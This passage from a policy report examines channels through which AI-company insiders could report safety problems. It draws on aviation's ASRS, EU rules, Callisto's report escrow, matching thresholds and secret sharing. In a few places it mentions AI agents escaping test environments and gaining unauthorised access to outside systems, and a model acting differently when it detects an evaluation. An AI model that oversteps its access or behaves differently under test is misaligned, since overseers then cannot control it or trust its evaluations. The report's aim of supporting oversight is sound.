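ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem either, but it sends alerts to organisations that can. In its first quarter it sent 130, received 108 responses, and learned that action was under way on 70. Later, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. ASRS sent an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

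### The waiver and the dispute over it

The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. A regulation forbids it from using a report to ASRS, or anything derived from one, in an enforcement action, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also waives the penalty for some violations that it discovers in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for the waiver:

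- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

If the person meets these conditions, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence.

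The original waiver protected everyone involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. In March 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish it. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. He also said at least one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. The aviation organisations all opposed him. Congressman John Burton calculated that about 28% of the enforcement actions had stopped only because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In the compromise that followed, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who reported, and wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

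The compromise also helped protect confidentiality. Under the old rules, NASA had to tell the FAA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. Now the reporter holds the stamped strip and decides whether to show it. An AI reporting channel could issue similar dated receipts, which would help an employee prove that she had reported a problem before her employer began criticizing her work.

The dispute also showed that ASRS was only partly independent. The FAA pays for it and decides how much immunity reporters get. NASA stayed out of the argument over the waiver. The system's defenders were a committee of Congress and the ASRS advisory committee, which included the aviation organisations. Connell said in 2018 that the system's funding had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept reaching new highs.

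### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the current rate at generally more than 10,000 a month and the total at more than 2.3 million. According to Connell, about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule, so many people report without needing the waiver. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, so these counts cannot show whether flying has become safer.

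The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, and NASA repeated in 2024 that ASRS had never breached a reporter's identity. Both agencies are responsible for the scheme, and neither cites an outside audit. Their statements also would not cover a pilot whose colleagues recognised the story in a published report. Still, if NASA had exposed a pilot to punishment, the pilots' union would have had strong reason to publicise it. The record is probably as good as the agencies claim, partly because ASRS keeps reporters' names only briefly.

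### A duty to report in Europe, and a service for British railways

American pilots can choose whether to report to ASRS. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and some ground staff to report significant safety risks within 72 hours, normally to their own employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. Employers must also accept voluntary reports about anything else, and appoint people to handle all reports independently.

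In return, the regulation protects people who report honest mistakes. Employers may not penalise them, except for wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. Authorities that learn of an unintended violation only through a report should not take action over it, though national criminal law can override this. The duty to report may also offer some protection, because it is harder to call someone disloyal for making a report the law requires.

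The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that the number of reports reaching the EU's central database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than air traffic grew. It also found that staff sometimes entered personal data into the database by mistake. Only seven member states had any arrangement with their judicial authorities about using reports in legal proceedings, although the Commission had no evidence of misuse. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what the authorities did with reports, and people who never learn what happened to a report have less reason to make another.

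British railways use a different kind of neutral body, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS), which its member companies pay for. CIRAS passes a worker's concern to the company responsible, without the worker's name, and relays the company's answer. The Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025) calls it the main independent mechanism for reporting rail safety incidents. The rail regulator also runs an anonymous whistleblowing service.

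An AI insider's report might resemble a report to CIRAS more than it resembles a pilot's account of a slip. The most common theme in recent CIRAS reports is local practice that departs from company rules or the national rule book. In one case, staff were carrying out the same dispatching procedure in several ways. CIRAS has also seen a slight rise in reports of intentional rule-breaking. So workers will report their employers' failings to a body their employers pay for, at least if it is separate from any one company. CIRAS is weaker on visibility, and several members it surveyed asked it to appear more often on site and at briefings.

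### What carries over to AI

The strongest argument for copying ASRS is the one that led to its creation: if one organisation discovers a hazard and tells nobody, the next may have to discover it the same way. AI developers face this risk too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents exceeded their limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

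The waiver is much harder to copy. Pilots feared the FAA, and the FAA could promise not to punish them. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and mainly fears her employer, and a government agency cannot promise that her employer won't fire her. The closest model is the Aviation Safety Action Program, under which an airline runs its own reporting scheme by agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA. The FAA (2003) protects the information it receives from these schemes from public disclosure. An AI developer could likewise promise not to discipline staff who report their own mistakes, but few AI researchers have a union that could enforce the promise.

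Reynard found human error in more than 70% of reports to ASRS, and most reporters freely admitted their own errors. The analysts don't need to establish who was right, because they are looking for patterns and nobody will be punished because of a report. But if an AI insider says that managers concealed an escape, someone has to get the logs and question the managers, and a body like ASRS could do neither.

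The exceptions for crimes and accidents would do more damage in AI than in aviation. Investigators will examine a plane crash whether or not the pilot writes to NASA, but an AI incident may stay secret unless an insider reports it. Breaking into another company's servers can be a crime, so under ASRS's rules, an engineer's report on the Hugging Face break-in might have gone to prosecutors with her name on it. An AI scheme should at least tell people about these exceptions before they give their names, and preferably let them report anonymously.

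Finally, a pilot's report is one of about 10,000 filed that month, from many airlines and private pilots. An AI scheme might receive only a few reports a month from a handful of developers. Deleting the developer's name would not hide much if only one company had a model like the one in the report.

### The possible holders compared

The table compares the places where an AI insider could take a report.

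| Holder | What it can compel | What others can make it hand over | Who pays | Whose trust it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Answers from staff; access to company logs | Its files, except privileged parts of an investigation | The company | Staff, above all when the report accuses a manager |
| Board committee | Documents and answers from executives | The same as the hotline | The company | Staff who think the directors favour the chief executive |
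| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows, often documents and testimony | Depends on the statute; an exemption from public-records requests may not stop a subpoena | Taxpayers | People who fear punishment for their own part |
| Neutral body without power to punish | Nothing | Whatever it has kept, which in ASRS's case does not include names | A regulator, or member companies | Reporters who want an investigation |
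| Non-profit | Nothing | Anything it can read | Donors | Companies, and staff who distrust its donors |
| Law firm | Nothing, unless it sues and obtains documents through the court | Little of what a client says in confidence to get legal advice | The client, donors or the firm itself | Companies |
| Journalist | Nothing, but can publish | Depends on the court, because laws protecting sources vary | The publisher | Companies, and reporters who lose control of the story |

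A company can act fastest on reports to its own hotline. If a test environment has an open route to the internet, someone inside the company can close it the same day. But NASA warns that fear of liability can distort the findings of a company's own reporting system, that reporters may hold back, and that the company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. A hotline is best for hazards that need fixing at once and do not implicate anyone senior.

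A board committee can investigate executives, and the full board can dismiss them. But the committee usually depends on those executives for information, and the board's power is limited in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. A committee is more useful if it has its own budget for outside lawyers and technical experts, and if staff can write to it without going through management.

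A regulator is the best recipient for a serious accusation if it has staff who understand the technology, because someone who accuses her employer usually wants the recipient to have the power to punish. The FAA's attempt to collect reports failed in 1975, but it was asking people to report their own mistakes. SB 53 fines the developer, not the engineer who made the mistake, so she has less to fear from the Attorney General than a pilot had from the FAA. In Europe, people can report to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

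For near misses and honest mistakes, a neutral body is the better choice. In the United States it would ideally be a federal agency without enforcement powers, such as NIST, which sets technical standards. SB 53 protects some reports to "a federal authority", so a covered employee who warned such an agency about a catastrophic risk should be protected, whereas she would not be if she warned a non-profit. Congress would need to forbid regulators and employers from using the reports against the people who made them. It should also name the agency in the law. Connell thought it mattered for trust that the law behind ASRS named NASA and not just "some third party". AI staff would need seats on an advisory committee, because aviation organisations used their seats on one to defend ASRS in 1979.

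Non-profits and law firms can help someone who has not yet decided what to do. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reported that Psst had about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of its encrypted safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away, and the vast majority wanted to stay anonymous. One of those who asked for support was Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, who sued its owner, Meta, for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Psst helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him. People who chose to contact Psst are not typical of technology workers, but their preference for speaking to a lawyer first suggests that a channel should offer legal advice before storage.

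A company is likely to treat sharing with a non-profit as a leak, as OpenAI's accusation against three of its safety researchers shows. Staff may also suspect a non-profit's motives if its donors campaign against AI companies or invest in a competitor. The non-profit should publish the names of its main donors and refuse money from AI developers.

A journalist can put pressure on a company that has ignored everyone else. In January 2022, Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, took two suitcases of phones, hard drives and documents to a hotel in Geneva to meet a reporter from the *Guardian*. He disclosed more than 100,000 records in total. He now thinks that employers watch their staff too closely for anyone to repeat this. Researchers at Harvard are developing a tool, MyPrivacyPolls Gray, that would deliver a leak to a journalist's inbox without storing a copy on its own servers. That would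 protect the source if the tool were breached, but the message would still be in the journalist's email. Anonymous leaks are also less persuasive than they used to be. In a webinar that GIJN reported on, Sandrine Rigaud, a former editor at the investigative network Forbidden Stories, said that AI has made forged documents easier to produce and more convincing, and that a leak is easier to check when the source can help.

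Every holder has to expect attacks on its systems. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting infrastructure. The safest approach is to keep as little data as possible, as ASRS does. A holder that must keep names longer, for example while it waits for a second report, can split custody among several parties so that none of them can read the reports alone.

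### Asking a question before reporting

Before choosing any of these recipients, an insider may want to know whether she has found a real problem. She can ask through AIWI's question service, "Third Opinion", without giving her name or any confidential information, and without committing to make a report. AIWI works with her to identify independent experts on the subject, asks them her question in confidence and passes on their answers.

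If she is still worried, AIWI helps her find an organisation whose advice is covered by legal privilege. Where the law allows, AIWI introduces the experts to that organisation so that they can help its lawyers understand the technology. It also helps her find money for legal costs. According to AIWI, most insiders seek support far too late.

Suppose an engineer sees signs that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. She could ask an expert, "How strong is the evidence of deception if a model's answers change when it appears to recognise an evaluation?" The expert might say that this is a known effect with a harmless explanation, which could save her from risking her job over nothing. Or the expert might say that it is serious and tell her what other signs to look for, which could help her show "reasonable cause" under SB 53 if she later reports the problem. However, an expert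 who has not seen the evidence can support her reasoning but cannot confirm her facts.

The service is less useful when her concern is what managers knew or decided, because she cannot describe that without revealing confidential information. An unusual technical question can also identify her, particularly if one of the experts has worked with her company and recognises the project. She should therefore ask about the general phenomenon, and ask AIWI not to contact anyone with ties to her employer. A question to AIWI is not a report to any of the recipients listed in SB 53, so if the danger is urgent, she should go to a lawyer or a regulator without waiting for the experts to reply.

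## Holding a report until others match it

Some insiders would report a problem only if a colleague reported it too. An escrow lets them file a report in private and holds it until another report matches it. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed such a system for sexual harassment at universities in *Information Escrows*, and a non-profit called Callisto later ran one for American students. Designers of an AI escrow can learn from both, but two reports of an AI incident are harder to match than two accusations against the same person.

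### Why nobody wants to go first

If one student accuses a professor of harassment, the university has to choose between her word and his, and he will probably attack her credibility. Her credibility is harder to attack once a second student accuses him, but the first student can't be sure anyone else will. This risk of reporting first is called the first-mover disadvantage. Ayres and Unkovic add that people are often unsure whether what happened to them was wrong. A student may not know what to make of a professor's lingering hug until she hears that others objected to it. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a safety test may wonder whether someone approved it.

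People can stay silent even when they know that others agree with them. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives the example of five people who oppose an employer's policy. One has already signed a public letter. The second will sign if the letter would then have at least two names, counting their own, the third if it would have three, and the last two if it would have five. The letter reaches three names and stops, because the next signer would be one of only four. If an intermediary collects the last two signatures privately and publishes them together, the letter reaches five names and everyone's condition is met.

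Cashman also cites experimental evidence that people think this way. Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht asked university students to vote on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Attaching names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views, and their willingness to be identified depended on how many others agreed. Employees have more to lose than these students did, so they may want more people to join them before they are identified.

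In an escrow, a reporter doesn't know whether her report is the first or the one that will trigger release. She has less reason to wait for someone else to go first, because nobody will see her report until another one matches it. Not knowing about other reports also makes hers more useful to investigators. After a public accusation, later accusers may copy the first one or honestly reinterpret their own memories in light of it. Someone who deposits a report without knowing of any other can't have copied it, so if two people describe the same unusual behaviour, the similarity is itself evidence. This assumes that the two haven't talked to each other, which is more likely for students in different years than for members of an AI safety team.

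An escrowed report also preserves what the reporter remembered at the time. The accused has no such record and may have to answer an accusation he first hears years later. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear a false accusation deposit their own accounts. An AI developer will usually have logs and emails but may delete them before the escrow releases anything, so a reporter should note which records exist and where the company keeps them.

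### The cost of reports that never match

A report that stays in escrow forever does nothing to stop the wrongdoing. Ayres and Unkovic call such reports orphaned and used a simulation to estimate how common these would be. In it, each harassing professor has between one and four victims. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10% chance of complaining directly, and 20% of those who stay silent will come forward if someone else does. When an escrow is available, 5% of those who would have complained directly use it instead, as do 15% of those who would have stayed silent. The escrow releases reports once two match.

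The escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, although about 74% of the deposited reports never matched. When the escrow required three matching reports, 97.1% never matched and the chance of an investigation fell.

An escrow can also do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have complained directly. In the simulation, the escrow reduced the chance of an investigation from 10% to 9.5% for a professor with only one victim. If 70% of victims would otherwise complain directly, the escrow reduced investigations overall. Even if only 10% would, the benefit disappeared once about 30% of those complainants switched to the escrow. The main assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of these effects.

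They concluded that an escrow is most likely to help when much wrongdoing goes unreported, more than one person is likely to know about it, and few accusations are false. An escrow would have suited OpenAI's exit agreement very well, because many departing employees had presumably seen the same document, which forbade them even to mention it. It would be poorly suited to a near miss that only one engineer noticed and fixed, because nobody else could match her report.

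The deposit page should warn about two further drawbacks. First, recipients may start to treat an unmatched report as weak. Ayres and Unkovic worried that a harasser might go unpunished for a first offence because authorities would wait for a second accuser. A company could similarly dismiss a lone engineer's complaint by pointing out that nobody else had complained.

Waiting can also forfeit a reward. The US False Claims Act allows a private person to sue over fraud against the government and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, but only the first person to bring the claim can do so. A separate programme pays 10–30% of the proceeds for original information that leads to successful enforcement of securities laws. An insider who thinks a developer lied to a government customer or to investors should see a lawyer before submitting a report that will be held until others match it.

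### Letting each reporter choose a threshold

Ayres and Unkovic would give everyone the same threshold, preferably two. But some people want more matching reports before theirs is released. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which each reporter sets her own threshold, which includes her own report. The system releases a group of matching reports only if the group is at least as large as the highest threshold set by anyone in it.

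Suppose the system holds three matching reports, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. It releases none of them, because only the first reporter would accept a group of two, and a group of three is too small for the third reporter. Then a fourth report arrives with a threshold of 3. The system releases the reports set at 2, 3 and 3, since a group of three is large enough for each of those reporters. It holds the report set at 5 until a fifth report arrives with a threshold of 5 or less.

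For any number *k*, the system releases all reports with a threshold of *k* or lower if there are at least *k* of them.

This flexibility may attract people who would not deposit a report under a threshold of two. But Ayres and Unkovic expected it to produce fewer investigations overall and thought it would be hard to explain. With thresholds of 4, 99, 2 and 3, for example, the system would hold four reports and release none, and the person who asked for a group of four might reasonably feel misled. The deposit page should explain that a report is released only when enough other reporters are also willing to be in a group of that size.

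Arun and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 50 people, or even 500, may suit those who accuse their own employer, because one or two companions may be little better than none. Dismissals at two technology companies give this some support. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, and Meta dismissed about 20 people for passing on internal material. The size of the group evidently did not deter either company, although neither group had formed through an escrow or made a joint report to a regulator.

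In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) calculates how much protection an escrow adds compared with speaking openly. In one example, 20% of a group will speak whatever the others do, the threshold is 70%, and the risk to each speaker falls steadily as more people join. Someone who speaks openly faces that risk at any turnout, while someone who uses the escrow faces it only if turnout reaches the threshold. The average risk is 0.55 below the threshold and 0.15 above it, and 62.5% of the possible levels of turnout lie below it. The added protection is therefore 0.625 × (0.55 − 0.15) = 0.25.

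Using the escrow also takes effort, valued at 0.06 in the same units. The reporter makes this effort every time but benefits only in the 37.5% of cases in which the escrow releases her report. The effort per success is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.375 = 0.16, which leaves a net gain of 0.09. If the effort were 0.10 instead, using the escrow would be worse than speaking openly. A slow form or doubts about the intermediary can therefore remove the advantage. The advantage also disappears if a large group is no safer than a small one. A different model applies if one report is enough to get action, as may be the case when an insider can point an investigator to a particular log.

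Low thresholds also make it easier to expose a genuine reporter. A manager who suspects that someone has reported him could ask a friend to submit a fake report against him. If the genuine report has a threshold of two, the escrow releases both. Arun and colleagues tie every report to a real identity, which the recipient learns on release, so the friend would at least be identified too. Cashman suggests adding a margin for people who might join in bad faith and then withdraw. A reporter who needs a group of three to stand by its account, and wants to allow for one plant, would set her threshold at four.

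### The chance of a match

If *n* other people know about an incident and each independently has a chance *p* of depositing a matching report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows the chance that enough of them deposit to meet a reporter's threshold when *p* is 10%, assuming they will all accept a group of that size.

| Other people who know | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
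|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | Impossible |
| 8 | 57% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 96% | 82% | 35% |

A threshold of two therefore works fairly well for something a whole team knows, and a threshold of five is realistic only for something a department knows. For 49 others to report the same thing at this rate, about 490 people besides the first reporter would have to know about it. Only a company-wide practice, such as an exit agreement, is likely to have that many witnesses.

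The most damning facts tend to have the fewest witnesses, so reports of them are less likely to be matched. In the earlier example, a manager decided at a meeting to tell nobody about a model's escape. Only the manager, the reporter and one other person attended, so only that other person could match a report of the meeting, and the chance of a match is 10%. If the reporter describes only what the log showed, 11 other people could match her report, and the chance rises to 69%. She might do better to deposit an account of the log for matching and keep her account of the meeting for an investigator.

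But colleagues don't make these decisions independently. Suppose that in half of all cases a recent dismissal has frightened all eight colleagues into silence, while in the other half each has a 20% chance of depositing a report. The average chance is still 10%. But someone who would deposit in either case has a 42% chance of finding at least one match, down from 57%. Someone who shares her colleagues' fears has an 83% chance, because she deposits only when they might too. Shared fear therefore most reduces the chance of a match for people who are willing to deposit when nobody else is.

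Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models hospital staff deciding whether to support a colleague's report. Supporting it means giving evidence, which draws attention to the witness's own conduct, and the people who know most may also have the most to hide. Staff may therefore all stay silent even when each of them privately believes the report. In the model, protecting the original reporter's job can lead to more reports without making managers any more likely to uphold them.

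This theory draws on NHS scandals and doesn't measure how often colleagues stay silent. But it could easily apply to an AI team. If a model escapes through a badly built test environment, the people who can confirm the escape may include those who built the environment. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of a cartel. The FAA's waiver for pilots works similarly.

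Even when two reports match, they may not be two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that before anyone reports a concern, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance it is justified, and that people are four times as likely to report a justified concern as an unjustified one. One report raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 80%. But if both reporters read the same message from the same colleague, the chance stays at 50% after the second report. Two reporters may still be safer together than one alone, but the investigator needs to ask each of them how they know.

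### What happened at Callisto

Callisto let students write a private, time-stamped record of a sexual assault, send it to their college, or enter the attacker's identity for matching. If another student named the same person, the college received the information and contacted the students. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* covers its third year, when 162,000 students had access to the service.

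| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Visitors since launch | 10,506, or 9.1% of undergraduates with access |
| Account holders who completed a record | 62% |
| Completed records that students sent to their college | 13.7% |
| Completed records that students entered for matching | 30.1% |
| Matching entries that matched, since launch in 2015 | 10% |
| Matching entries that matched, in 2017–18 | 15% |

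More than twice as many records went into matching as went straight to a college, so there was demand for the escrow. But most entries had no match. If 15% of the 30.1% matched, about 4.5% of completed records reached a college through matching, compared with 13.7% that students sent directly. Simply letting students write an account and send it in seems to have produced about three times as many reports as the escrow did.

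The match rate also suggests that few victims made entries. Callisto stated that repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults and average six each. If each of the six assaults had a different victim at the same college, a student who entered a name would have five potential matches. If each of those five had a 10% chance of making an entry, 41% of entries should match. A match rate of 15% implies a chance of only about 3%. The estimate is rough because some victims attend other colleges and recent entries have had little time to match, but anyone planning an AI escrow should repeat the calculations above with a *p* of 3%. With eight other witnesses and a threshold of two, the chance of a match is then 22%.

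The share of undergraduates who visited the site in 2017–18 also varied widely, from 1.5% at one campus to 35% at another. At colleges that had used Callisto for several years, the number of matching entries per student had risen 4.5 times. An escrow may therefore need years of publicity before it holds enough reports to match many of them.

Callisto's best-known claim is that survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report their assault to their college or the police than survivors who did not. This does not show that the website caused them to report, because the visitors may mostly have been people who were already thinking about reporting. If 100 out of 1,000 survivors visited a site that had no effect, 36 of them might still report, along with 54 of the other 900. Visitors would then be six times more likely to report (36% compared with 6%). The overall rate would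 be 9%, which fits Callisto's statement that fewer than 10% of survivors report.

An earlier version of this figure was five times, and Arun and colleagues considered it strong evidence for escrows. They also cited a fall in the average time students took to report, from 11 months to 4. The same objection applies to both figures. A better test would introduce the service at some colleges before others, in random order, and compare the total number of reports at each.

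Callisto has since replaced the campus service with Callisto Vault, which does not file reports with anyone. When two survivors name the same person, a legal counsellor explains their options and leaves the decision to them. According to Callisto, 15% of entries matched during a two-year pilot, and some matches connected survivors on different campuses. Callisto's *Our Impact* adds that the service opened to every American college in autumn 2023, that survivors in 49 states have created accounts, and that some matches involve three or more people. Callisto does not give the total number of entries or matches, so these results do not show how much the wider access has helped.

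Matches between campuses show the value of a shared escrow. AI researchers and their managers often move between a small number of developers. If each company ran its own escrow, reports about the same manager from people at different companies would never be matched.

### When wrongdoers know the threshold

A release threshold can also influence the people it is meant to catch. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) analyses a manager who can commit two offences, each seen by a different employee. A judge convicts him if the accusations make it likely enough that he committed at least one offence, and the punishment is severe. An employee whose accusation doesn't lead to a conviction suffers retaliation, and some employees have grudges or loyalties unrelated to the offences.

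In equilibrium, the judge convicts the manager only if both employees accuse him. If one accusation were enough, the severe punishment would deter him completely, so the judge would know he was innocent and have no reason to convict. The manager responds by committing at most one offence, since one witness's accusation is not enough to convict him.

This makes the employees' reports less reliable. An employee who saw an offence can infer that her colleague probably saw nothing and won't support her, so she is less willing to speak. An employee who saw nothing but dislikes the manager can infer that her colleague may well have seen something, so she is more willing to make a false accusation. As the punishment becomes more severe, the accusations become almost useless as evidence and offences remain common. Adding witnesses makes the problem worse.

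Keeping the reports secret until both employees have accused the manager does not solve this. Pei and Strulovici argue that people make more false accusations under perfect secrecy because they risk nothing by doing so. Employees will fear retaliation again if there is any chance of a leak.

They find two remedies. One is to judge each accusation separately. The manager's decisions about the two offences then no longer depend on each other, and an employee who sees one offence learns nothing about what her colleague saw. This can produce results that look unfair. Suppose a defendant has a 49.5% chance of having committed each of two offences, and certainly did not commit both. If the standard for conviction is 50%, he goes free despite being 99% likely to be guilty of something, while a defendant with a 51% chance of having committed a single offence is convicted. The other remedy is to make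 the punishment mild enough that one accusation can be enough to convict. Fewer managers then offend, but those who do tend to commit both offences.

Many AI incidents do not fit this model. The Hugging Face break-in could have happened without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. Several people investigated it, and computer systems keep records that an investigator can check. The model fits better when a manager privately pressures staff. Suppose he wants evaluators to soften their findings before a product launch. If he knows that the escrow waits for two reports, he can pressure only one of them. This is easier in a company that divides information among its staff, because few people see the same thing.

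An AI escrow can reduce the problem by using a match only to start an investigation. The investigator should then judge each alleged event on its own evidence, including the logs, and should not infer a manager's guilt from the number of complaints. People should also remain free to report directly without waiting for a match, so that a manager who pressures only one evaluator still risks being reported.

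### What counts as a match

Harassment reports can be matched by the accused person's name, and Ayres and Unkovic suggest that an escrow could compare something as simple as that person's email address. AI incidents have no equivalent identifier. One employee might describe the Hugging Face break-in as an escape from a test environment, another might describe it as the use of stolen login details, and a third might complain that the company took days to notice. These reports of the same incident might not share a single keyword.

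The escrow could ask reporters to choose tags, but each kind of tag has weaknesses.

| Tag | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company-wide practices, such as exit agreements | Matches unrelated complaints |
| Manager | Concealment, pressure or retaliation | Witnesses may blame different people |
| Model | Faults that several teams notice | Attracts unrelated reports if the model is widely used |
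| Test or project | A single event that a team saw | People outside the team may not know its name |
| Broken safety commitment | Repeated breaches of a published policy | Reporters may cite different commitments, or none |

If tags are too broad, the escrow releases reports early. Suppose it holds 20 reports about one developer, each about a different event. Those reports form 190 possible pairs, and if each report has one of ten equally common tags, about 19 pairs will match by accident. Each accidental match would send the recipient reports from two people who cannot support each other's accounts, leaving both exposed in the way they used the escrow to avoid.

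With 1,000 narrow tags, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.2. But two people who saw the same event may then choose different tags. If a colleague who deposits a report picks the same tag one time in five, a 10% chance that they deposit a report becomes a 2% chance that they match the first one. With eight other witnesses and a threshold of two, the chance of release falls from 57% to 15%. A tag for the reporter's own team can also be too narrow, since researchers studying a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh found that most harassment victims were the only victim on their team.

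A sensible compromise is to ask every reporter the same short list of questions: which developer, which model, which test or project, roughly when, and who made the decision. The escrow could treat two reports as a possible match if they name the same developer and agree on at least two of the other answers. It should accept "don't know" as an answer, and ask for the month rather than the exact date because two people will rarely remember the same day. Before opening to the public, it could test the questions by asking volunteers to report the same fictional incident from different points of view and counting how many reports match.

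Unless cryptography can do the comparison, someone has to confirm that a possible match is real, as Psst's staff do. Ayres and Unkovic would let the intermediary reject reports made in bad faith. They point out that honest reports can pose a harder problem, because two accusations against the same person may differ greatly in seriousness. One student may accuse a professor of demanding sex for grades, while another accuses him of telling offensive jokes in lectures. Releasing these reports together would leave the first student almost as exposed as if she had complained alone. An AI escrow would face the same problem if one engineer reported that a manager had hidden a model's escape and another reported that he had filed a safety document late. The escrow should ask the engineer with the more serious accusation whether she accepts the match, without identifying the other reporter.

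Matching reports by the name of the accused can miss a pattern across a department. If seven students each accuse a different professor in the mathematics department, no two reports match, but the department clearly has a problem. Ayres and Unkovic considered adding a second threshold, such as four reports about one department within three years. They tentatively decided against it because it would complicate matching and be hard to explain. They also noted that a fixed number would treat a large history department and a tiny classics department alike.

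The idea is more attractive for AI, because a developer that repeatedly skips its own safety tests may do so on a different model each time, with different witnesses. The escrow service could tell a regulator how many reports of skipped tests it holds about one company, for example five, without releasing them. The company would be alerted if the regulator asked it about the reports, so each reporter should agree to this disclosure when she deposits hers. She should also be able to have her report released without waiting for a match if the danger is urgent.

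## Building an escrow that no one can open early

An escrow has to collect reports in one place to compare them, which makes it an obvious target. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's legal director, told Columbia Journalism Review that acting collectively "requires a centralization of information". Cryptographers have since designed escrows that can compare reports before anyone can read them.

### The weakness of a single holder

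If one non-profit stores every report along with the key that decrypts them, a hacker or a dishonest employee can read them all. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018), which describes the cryptography behind Callisto's matching service, explains that if any employee has the key, a subpoena obliges the organisation to make that employee use it. If nobody there can decrypt the files, the organisation can only hand over unreadable text.

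A single holder may also get fewer matches because, as Arun and colleagues point out, witnesses to the same wrongdoing may not trust the same organisation. One engineer may avoid the company's ombudsman and another may avoid a non-profit because of its donors, so their reports are never matched. A group of holders with different backers could attract both engineers, because neither would have to trust any single member.

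### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose five organisations each run a server, and any three should be able to rebuild a report. The reporter's device encrypts the report with a key, which is a number. Real keys have dozens of digits, but say this one is 12. The device picks two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and combines them with the key to define the curve *y* = 12 + 5*x* + 2*x*². It then sends each server a different point on the curve.

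| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece (*y*) | 19 | 30 | 45 | 64 | 87 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out the curve and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. Two holders can't, because every possible key has a curve that fits their two points. For example, holders 1 and 2 could still have the pieces 19 and 30 if the key were 10, since *y* = 10 + 8*x* + *x*² gives those values. Real systems use only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime number, so that the size of a piece reveals nothing about the key.

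The report also survives if two servers fail. Freedom of the Press Foundation described a tool called Sunder that uses the same method. An activist could give, say, eight news organisations an encrypted copy of her research, which they could open only if five of them combined their pieces.

If each server had an independent 5% chance of a break-in each year, the yearly chance of break-ins at three or more of the five would be about 0.1%. But the risks may not be independent. If all five servers run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Arun and colleagues suggest writing several versions of the software separately and stopping the system if their outputs differ. One court could also subpoena all five holders if they were all non-profits in California, so some of them should be in other countries.

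### Secure Allegation Escrows, step by step

Secret sharing keeps the reports closed, but the holders still need to find out which reports match. Secure Allegation Escrows, a design by Arun and colleagues, finds the matches in four steps.

First, people register before they have anything to report. An authority, such as the employer or an independent body that checks passports, certifies each person's identity. The person's device then creates a batch of single-use keys, perhaps ten a year, and sends every holder a piece of each one. The holders jointly stamp the keys without seeing them whole. Each holder also records the person's name next to a code that the holders can later recalculate together from the key. A dishonest holder could warn a manager that an employee registered the day after arguing with him, so Arun and colleagues suggest that a company could ask all its staff to register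 when they join.

To file a report, she connects through an anonymity network such as Tor and presents an unused key with its stamp, which shows that she has registered without revealing who she is. She sends her encrypted account, her threshold, and a short description for matching, such as the name of the accused and a type of wrongdoing chosen from a list. The description and the key that decrypts her account are split among the holders.

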